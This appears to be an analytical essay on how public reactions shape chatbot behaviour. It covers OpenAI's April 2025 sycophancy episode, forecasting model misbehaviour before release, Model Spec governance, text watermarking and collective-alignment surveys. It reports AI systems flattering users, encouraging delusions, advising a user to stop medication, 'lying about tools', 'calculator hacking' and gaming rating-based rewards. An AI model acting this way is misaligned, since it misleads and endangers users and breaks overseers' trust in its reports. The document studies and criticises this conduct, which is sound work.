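The people and businesses around a chatbot adjust to it, and they are harder to change back than the chatbot itself. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had become attached to GPT-4o protested, and the company restored it to paying customers within days. OpenAI didn't retire the model from ChatGPT until the following February, so even a developer that had decided to drop a model and had full technical control over it needed another six months. Some of those users may have had good reasons for wanting it back. But if attachment alone can keep a model in use, its continued use doesn't show that it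 has passed any test.

It also matters who can undo a practice. A society that has discovered a norm should be able to reverse it if it turns out to be wrong, without relying on the company that introduced the behavior. New York can reverse its own school rules, but ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI to reverse a default.

### An illustration in numbers

A small model can show how a process may settle without anyone discovering anything. It is only an illustration, and the numbers don't come from any real product. Let b be the level of some behavior in a released chatbot, such as how much it flatters, and let a be the level the public tolerates. Both run from 0 to 1. In each round of release and reaction, the public gets used to the chatbot and moves a share h of the way toward b. The developer responds to complaints and moves the behavior a share r of the way toward a. The new levels are:

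new a = a + h(b − a)

new b = b − r(b − a)

Now multiply the first line by r and the second by h, and add them. The term r·h·(b − a) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The sum r·a + h·b therefore has the same value after every round as it had at the start. Meanwhile, each round multiplies the gap between b and a by 1 − h − r. If h and r are above zero and add up to less than 1, the gap shrinks toward nothing, and both levels approach a single value:

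final level = (r·a₀ + h·b₀) / (r + h)

Here a₀ and b₀ are the starting levels. The table gives three cases.

| Public tolerates at first (a₀) | Behavior at release (b₀) | Public's share (h) | Developer's share (r) | Both settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

If the number of complaints depends on the gap, complaints disappear in all three cases. With a release at 0.8, they disappear at the same speed whichever side moves more, because h and r add up to 0.4 either way. After five rounds, about 8% of the original complaints remain. A developer that looked only at complaints could not tell whether it had given people what they wanted or people had stopped wanting it.

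The developer could tell by also looking at how much it had changed the product. When both settle at 0.65, the developer has moved the behavior by only 0.15 of the original 0.6 gap, so the public must have moved by the other 0.45. Real developers could make a rough version of this comparison. If complaints about a behavior fall a lot while the behavior hardly changes, people have either got used to it or left.

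The case with a release at 0.4 shows that the final level alone isn't enough to judge whether a developer listened to the public. It ends at 0.35, the same level as the responsive developer's case, but here the developer hardly listened and had simply released something closer to what people already accepted. If the same slow developer releases at 0.8 instead, the final level is 0.65. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the first release, which the public has no part in choosing.

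The model represents the public as a single number, although people differ and the most annoyed may leave. It also leaves out rival products, teachers and job applicants. Some behaviors become more irritating with time, which would make h negative. The model also doesn't identify the right level. The public's original 0.2 may have been an uninformed prejudice, in which case 0.65 could be an improvement.

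The most important thing the model leaves out is reasons. Suppose that in each round, the public also moves 2% of the way toward some fixed level that the arguments and evidence support. Even with this weak pull, a and b both end up at that level wherever they started, but it can take a long time. With h = 0.3 and r = 0.1, covering half of the remaining distance takes about 140 rounds. With h = 0.1 and r = 0.3, it takes fewer than 50. So a society may be learning and still spend years close to where the developer started, and a developer that listens speeds up the learning.

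### What researchers have proved about retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a machine learning paper, proves results about a related process, in which predictions change what they predict. For example, if a bank thinks a borrower is risky, it charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, and the new model changes borrowers' behavior again. The paper calls a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. It calls a model optimal if its errors on the data it produces are at least as small as any other model's errors would be on the data that other model would produce.

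They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model under three conditions, which concern how people react and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes only gradually as the model or the data change. A number β limits how fast.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl that curves upward at least as much as a number γ requires.
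- The data don't react too strongly to the model. The sensitivity ε, which measures how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, is less than γ/β.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. Even when it does, that model may not be optimal.

One of their examples, with numbers added here, shows how the two can differ. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A forecaster who starts at 70% finds that the coin now lands heads 74% of the time. She changes her forecast to 74%, then to 74.8%, and settles at 75%, where her forecast matches the true chance. But her average squared error would be smaller if she forecast about 83%. The true chance would then be about 77%, so her forecast would be too high, but the coin would be more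 lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

The result shows that a process can stop changing without having reached the best point, even by its own measure. It doesn't show that people would be better off at the optimal point than at the stable one, because "optimal" here means best for the forecaster, who gets there by pushing the coin. Similarly, a company could raise its approval scores by making its users easier to please. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that if the loss is strongly convex with parameter γ and changes at a limited rate L as the data change, stable and optimal models can't be further apart than 2Lε/γ. The difference is therefore small if people hardly react to the model, which makes ε small.

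These proofs don't apply directly to chatbots because they assume a bowl-shaped loss, and the loss in training a large language model isn't bowl-shaped. They also assume that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it, which rules out people getting used to anything. So the end point in their theorem doesn't depend on the start, unlike in the illustration above.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the data often change abruptly in practice, because decision-makers act when a prediction crosses a threshold, and gives an example in which retraining alternates between two models forever. A chatbot company could cycle similarly if it added warnings after every report of harm and removed them after every wave of complaints about preaching. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026)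 covers several models that retrain at once, and finds a stable outcome under the same kind of condition. That setting is closer to the real market, where Gemini and Claude also affect what people expect of ChatGPT. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the stable point may be unfair as well as suboptimal.

### Systems that change the preferences they serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is about people whose preferences change. In one example, an AI system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories that would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this now, but once it has happened he will want more. If the system's score at each step is whatever Bob would give it at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories loses it 100 points the first time and gains it 100 each time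 after that. Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

Asking Bob again doesn't reliably fix the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that even if a developer regularly retrains a system on a person's current preferences, that person may repeat preferences the system gave them. This is a serious difficulty for iterative deployment, which relies on asking again. They also argue that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings has a similar flaw. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a higher score by persuading or flattering them.

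To say that a system influenced someone, one needs to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare people's preferences with those they would have developed if the system had done nothing. This comparison is simple in their mathematics, but making it for ChatGPT would require a group of people whom chatbots hadn't affected, and such people are increasingly hard to find.

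They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and find faults in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. One of their own proposals allows a system to influence someone only if the person would prefer the result to inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. Bob's system fails this test because Bob, as he is now, objects. Their deliberately simple examples show what training can reward, not how often real chatbots have changed what their users want.

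### When experience improves people's judgment

People can form sound preferences by using AI. A student may resent a tutoring program in September because it gives her hints instead of answers, and be glad of it in June because she can now solve the problems herself. The program changed what she wanted and made her a better judge. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that beneficial influence may be the whole purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Films or alarming headlines may also have shaped the opinions people held before they used AI.

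In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. This is a good defense of learning from experience, but a single default doesn't meet Mill's condition, because people who have used only a flattering chatbot haven't experienced the alternative.

Researchers could tell a discovered norm from a habit by randomly assigning people different defaults. One group of students might start with a tutor that gives hints, and another group with a tutor that gives answers. After several months, the groups would swap for long enough to get to know the other version. Then each student would choose a tutor, with neither preselected. If most students chose the same tutor regardless of which they had started with, they would probably have learned something about the tutors. If each group chose the tutor it had started with, habit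 would be the better explanation. About 400 students per group, not counting those who leave the study, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups.

Neither result would settle the question alone. Both groups might choose the tutor that gives answers because it is appealing, even if it is bad for their learning, so researchers would also have to measure what the students had learned and ask their teachers. The groups might also continue to disagree about something harmless. In Bicchieri's example, some societies greet by bowing and others by shaking hands, and either works as long as people agree. Whether a chatbot uses its user's first name may be a similar matter.

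People's reasons also provide evidence. A student who has learned something can usually explain what changed her mind, and her explanation should have some effect on people who haven't used the tutor. If the arguments for a product convince only its users, they may have come up with those arguments after getting used to it. Researchers can check any factual claims people give as reasons, such as "I understand fractions better now".

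Existing comparisons between users of different chatbots are much weaker evidence, because people chose which one to use. Developers could do better with little extra effort, since they already assign versions at random in A/B tests. They would need to run some of these tests for months and ask users how a chatbot should behave, as well as counting how often they return. They would also need to start soon after a behavior first appears, because random assignment can't remove the effect of years of earlier use.

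## How public reactions become training and launch signals

Before OpenAI gives everyone a new version of ChatGPT, it runs an A/B test on a small number of users. OpenAI looks at how those users rate answers, which of two answers they prefer and how they use the product. These measures record what people liked and did but not how they think a chatbot ought to behave, so OpenAI has to infer that.

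### Whose reactions reach the developer

After launch, OpenAI also hears from people through complaints, news stories and lawsuits. Every channel misses somebody.

| Channel | Who is heard | Over what period | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Users who choose to rate an answer | One answer, usually rated on the spot | Users who never rate, or who regret the advice later |
| Side-by-side choice | Users who see two answers and pick one | One answer | Users who wanted neither |
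| Usage patterns | All users, including those who never give an opinion | Days to months | People who don't use the product |
| A/B test | A small sample of users | The length of the test | Non-users, and users whom the product affects slowly |
| Complaints | People annoyed or hurt enough to write | Hours to months | The mildly annoyed and the contented |
| Press, regulators and courts | Anyone whose case a reporter, official or lawyer takes up | Weeks to years | People with small or hard-to-prove harms |

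OpenAI didn't always pay much attention to usage. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them that some colleagues objected in early 2023 when the company began tracking how often people used the chatbot. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

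An OpenAI spokesperson said that when people return to ChatGPT, it shows they find it useful. That is often true, but people also return to things they would rather use less. If return rates are used to measure satisfaction, a lonely person who talks to ChatGPT for six hours a day counts as a satisfied customer. In OpenAI's research with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

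In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company first noticed this behavior in ChatGPT through these emails. Its investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

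People affected by someone else's use of a chatbot have to complain outside the product. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, one woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 because her son had become delusional while using ChatGPT, which had advised him to quit his medication and ignore his parents. He may well have liked those answers, while she had reason to object but no way to do so within ChatGPT.

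### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. For the April 2025 update, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and more recent data. They also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on these ratings in this way before, because it had collected them for years. But OpenAI's first report on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes learning from such ratings as part of its normal method, so only the way it used them may have been new.

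OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As a made-up example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The result reverses once user ratings count for more than a third. Two changes that each added 20% would therefore look harmless in separate tests, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

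OpenAI then tested the update. The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily.

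The staff who tried the model by hand were less happy. OpenAI says some of them felt its behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI had identified the problem before the public saw it. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to its users' approval than to its testers' doubts.

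OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of its flattery. Fortune described a screenshot in which someone claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and the chatbot encouraged the idea. Another user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

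### A failure that the public exposed

Within three days, public use led OpenAI to act on a problem that its formal tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems and understand what matters most to users.

But the A/B tests also exposed the model to the public, and users in those tests had preferred HH. Perhaps this was because they judged answers privately, one at a time, while people on social media could see ChatGPT calling everyone a genius, which made its praise less convincing. The people who complained may also have had different tastes from those in the tests. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and a few days of angry posts can't show what most of them thought.

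Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the Model Spec already told models "don't be sycophantic". The public discovered that OpenAI had broken this rule, and the company learned that its way of measuring approval could reward doing so. The outcry may still have strengthened the norm, because people who privately disliked the flattery could now see that many others did too.

The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI therefore reversed the largest increase in flattery after a few days but left a smaller one in place. This gives some support to the worry that gradual changes go uncorrected, though users may have tolerated GG because they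 liked its other improvements.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before launches, let users choose among several personalities, and invite volunteers to try some models early. It also said that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when A/B results looked good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, because fully removing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how developers train models.

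OpenAI has kept several of these promises at least in part. In the system card (safety document) for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported that early measurements on real conversations showed 69% less sycophancy among free users and 75% less among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. By that autumn, customers could also choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky".

OpenAI also began testing for related harms. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update that reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI built its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter these problems.

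A test can influence a launch without blocking it. OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 models even though it reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on its mental health test and that both models had slipped slightly on emotional reliance. Small declines on deliberately hard tests may not justify stopping a release, and early measurements on real conversations suggested a slight improvement on mental health. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over the model's honesty with users, is better evidence that behavior can now block a launch.

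The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to check, and some later decisions work against it. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that Altman told staff in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings. Altman reportedly thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from its effect on engagement. He may be right, since a developer can use ratings without letting them outweigh everything else, but daily use is a poor substitute for asking people months later whether ChatGPT was good for them.

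Users can also press for the behavior that OpenAI is trying to reduce. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that devoted GPT-4o users disliked the newer model's extra guardrails.

### Testing a model on past conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate how a model will behave before anyone outside the company uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

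1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another AI model count each known kind of misbehavior, and use the rate as a forecast.
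5. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 models, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use them to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may miss some of the most private and work-related uses.

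OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts.

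Simply assuming that a new model will behave like the last one turned out to be a tougher competitor. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer on 11 of 20 behaviors but was no more accurate overall. It did better on behaviors whose rates changed a lot, winning on 8 of 11, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which those will be. A selection of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 answers, shows how uneven the forecasts were:

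| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search for something, was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, and OpenAI thinks it can reduce those differences. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

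The figures in the table also come from a forecast that the team revised after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The original forecasts, which they registered before release, didn't beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. So the method is promising, but the team hasn't yet shown that it can reliably replace watching what happens after a release.

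Emotional reliance matters most to the question of how a chatbot should treat people. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall slightly, but it rose to about one answer in 3,100. Differences between the simulation and the product may explain this error too. The error may also have arisen because dependence develops over many exchanges, while the simulation produces one answer at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. The researchers tracked 20 behaviors, but flattery itself wasn't one of them.

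The method also can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, and old conversations can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

Outsiders can run a weaker version. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. In the main paper, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough for a university to check some of a company's claims about ordinary conversations. But WildChat was much less useful for predicting misbehavior in tasks where a model uses tools, and the developer still has the best evidence.

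### How much this weakens the case for early release

Deployment Simulation depends on earlier releases because it replays conversations that people had with earlier models. OpenAI couldn't have used it before releasing ChatGPT. Once such conversations exist, a developer can learn a lot about its next model without exposing the public to it. A new company could even start with WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with another company's chatbot.

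The method might well have caught the April 2025 problem. HH's flattery was common and often obvious from a single answer, so replaying March conversations should have revealed the increase if someone had told the grading model to look for it or the automatic search had detected it. OpenAI would still have had to act on the result, and before launch it overruled its testers' doubts because users in the A/B test were happy.

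The simulation removes much of the need to use the public to find out how often a new model breaks a known rule. It does little to replace release as a way of learning what people want, because it discards the user's next message and measures only what the model does. OpenAI could have replayed a million conversations with GPT-5.2 Instant to measure how often it told people to breathe, but it had to ask people or wait for complaints to learn that they minded. It could have asked a few thousand volunteers before releasing the model to everyone.

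## Who decides what gets revised

Critics of iterative deployment object in particular to the company deciding how to respond to public reactions. It chooses among conflicting reactions, revises the model as it sees fit, and can then describe the result as what society worked out. For example, OpenAI could have learned from a survey of volunteers whether people wanted a chatbot that told them to breathe, but it would still have decided how to respond.

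### How OpenAI amends the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company changes its written rules. It usually revises them in response to problems that the public raises, problems that staff notice during development, changes in its safety policies, or new capabilities or products. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an amendment. A group of staff from across the company then approves the final text, and outsiders have no vote.

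OpenAI says that many changes to its Model Spec since the first version in 2024 came from feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate attempts to gather democratic input. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said that early results from pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of its edits. But larger changes can come from inside the company. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. It had already been using these principles in its own work on teen safety.

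The Model Spec usually describes behavior no more than three months ahead of what OpenAI's models already do. An outsider who wants something the company isn't already building therefore has little chance of seeing it in the document soon. Staff treat a mismatch between a model and the Model Spec as a serious bug, but they may fix it by changing either the model or the rule. Changing the rule sometimes makes sense, as when a model handles a sensitive request better than OpenAI expected when it wrote the rule. But OpenAI could also change a rule to permit a behavior merely because users had got used to it.

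The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user, guideline. Platform rules come from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025).

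OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that public proposals are less likely to succeed the higher they go in this order. This is sensible for a rule against helping people make bombs, which a majority in a survey shouldn't be able to remove. But it gives the public the most influence over defaults that users could already change and the least over rules they can't.

### The watermark that OpenAI withheld

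The Model Spec covers how a model behaves, but OpenAI has also made product decisions that don't appear there, such as whether to let people detect ChatGPT's writing.

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect but readers can't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed one while working at OpenAI and described it in 2022. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson replaced the random choice with one that depends on a secret key. From the key and the last few tokens, the software computes a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. If the candidate's probability is p, its score is r^(1/p), and the software picks the candidate with the highest score.

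Each token still comes up with probability p, so the text reads normally to anyone without the key. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. A detector with the key recalculates r for every token and averages ln(1/(1 − r)). The average is about 1 for human-written text and 1.5 where the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Over a few hundred tokens, chance would almost never produce such a difference. Translating the text into another language and back replaces the tokens, which destroys the pattern.

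The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough of the text. OpenAI had run two surveys in April 2023. In one, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't. More than a year later, according to the *Journal*, the survey of users still strongly influenced staff discussions about a release.

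OpenAI gave different reasons in public. It said the watermark survived light paraphrasing but was easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that watermarking could stigmatize non-native English speakers who use AI.

Both concerns are real, but neither is decisive. A detector that catches only students who paste in an answer unchanged would still help a teacher, as long as she didn't treat a negative result as proof of honest work. The concern about non-native speakers applies even more strongly to the detectors schools already had, which estimate from writing style whether a text is machine-written. In a 2023 study led by Weixin Liang at Stanford University, seven of these detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Simple English doesn't trigger a watermark detector. The detector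 would flag people who had used ChatGPT to polish their own work, but a school could allow that.

The two surveys' findings are compatible, since someone can want a detector to exist and still prefer a chatbot without one. The worldwide survey could include teachers who don't use ChatGPT but read its output, whereas the second covered only customers, who could switch to a competitor. The *Journal*'s account suggests that OpenAI gave more weight to the customers' views.

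The customers' answer also depended on what rivals did. Each company may fear being the first to watermark, even if all of them would accept a rule that applied to everyone. Google has since weakened this excuse. In October 2024, its researchers reported in *Nature* that they had watermarked Gemini's text and that users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally in a comparison of about 20 million answers.

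The law has partly changed the outcome. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to mark generated images, video and audio, but not text. Starting in August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark generated text as well, in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. EU lawmakers moved to give systems already on the market some extra months. Developers can choose the method, so the law doesn't require the watermark that OpenAI built, but OpenAI can no longer decide on its own whether to mark ChatGPT's text in Europe.

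### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI responded much faster to its customers in August 2025. On August 7, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Some users had built work routines around GPT-4o, and others had come to treat it as a friend. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of one large Reddit forum in which posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

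Within a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of the things people liked about it mattered to them. The model returned to subscribers' menus within a week, but free users didn't get it back. Altman also promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it again.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI told subscribers that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used feedback from GPT-4o's fans to improve the personality of later models and add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Thousands of people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

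The figure of 0.1% makes demand look smaller than it was, because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. The *Financial Times* had reported in October 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it. If that was still true, 0.1% of all users would be about 2% of those who had the choice. That is a small minority, but ChatGPT is so large that it means several hundred thousand people. They also had to select the model themselves, because GPT-5 and its successors were the default.

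The August protest was effective for several reasons. The protesters paid OpenAI every month, they all wanted the same thing, and the company could satisfy them by restoring GPT-4o to a menu. OpenAI had also surprised them, which made an apology easy to justify. By February there were fewer protesters, and OpenAI had newer models to offer. Several families had also sued the company over deaths and mental breakdowns that they blamed on conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the retirement to low use, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits influenced the decision.

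OpenAI may have been right to retire GPT-4o. If the model was harming some vulnerable users, the loyalty of others wasn't a good enough reason to keep it. But OpenAI decided whose reaction counted both times. The protest got paying users another six months with the model and probably helped make later models warmer, but it gave users no say over when those six months would end.

### Asking a thousand people

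Protests overrepresent people with strong feelings and time to post. OpenAI tried to ask a wider group in its collective alignment study. The company published the study on August 27, 2025, and introduced it with the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third were in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. They all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking, in their own language if they wished. Three of the answers reflected different opinions about how a chatbot should respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

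To compare participants' views with the Model Spec, OpenAI told a reasoning model to apply the Spec and rank the same four answers. Participants didn't read the Spec. On average, they agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about what a chatbot should be willing to say about politics, sex, violence, pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

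The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data about human preferences, so its agreement with people may come partly from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Running the same model without the Model Spec would help separate the two. If it still agreed with people 80% of the time, the original figure would be weak evidence about the rules.

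The average also depends on which prompts OpenAI chose. Suppose people agreed with the ranker 90% of the time on honesty and 60% on political and sexual content. If two-thirds of the prompts were about honesty, overall agreement would be 80%. If only a third were, it would be 70%, even though nobody's opinion had changed. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used the same participants, lists the 12 principles behind the prompts, including being empathetic, expressing uncertainty, avoiding erotica and gore, and refusing neutrally. Participants could object to how a chatbot answered such prompts, but they couldn't add a subject such as the watermark.

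### From rankings to rules

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. In the other, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings, so OpenAI expects to need automation as it consults more people.

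The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the traits of a person or group to manipulate them. The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician or party. OpenAI calls this kind of change a clarification of what it already intended.

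OpenAI rejected one of two more ambitious proposals and postponed the other. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to write political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. The company said this matched its existing intentions, but that it needed to do more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) concludes that OpenAI, not the surveyed public, has the final authority.

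The refusal on political content was reasonable. Someone who wants help persuading her uncle to vote isn't thinking about a campaign that sends each of ten million voters a different message. The study covered only answers to individual prompts, so it couldn't show what participants thought about the danger of such a campaign. OpenAI could have explained that danger and asked them again.

OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals, and lists this as a limitation of the study. Someone who prefers a frank answer about one conspiracy theory may not want the general rule that an employee or an AI model infers from her ranking. OpenAI says that getting the "ground truth" would require asking people directly about each proposed change and its effects. It also says that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, partly because people find those parts hard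 to interpret.

Checking would have been quite easy, since Hitzig and colleagues brought 685 of the original participants back for their own follow-up. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which 51 people read two complete sets of rules for AI and chose which they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI across the United States. Another 50 people judged individual rules. These samples are too small to represent a country, but they show that ordinary people can review finished rules, not only single answers.

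Hitzig and colleagues also recorded how much participants disagreed. After removing unusable material, they had about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to legally avoid hiring them. On average, participants favored both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that didn't scold the manager, but few answers could do both well.

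The researchers then used language models and human review to make a shorter list for each prompt, keeping up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. Under the list for the sexist manager, the model should warn him about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the benefits of women in leadership, and not help him advertise to men only. The list leaves out the moral objection and the neutral tone. The participants never agreed to this compromise, though it may be a good one.

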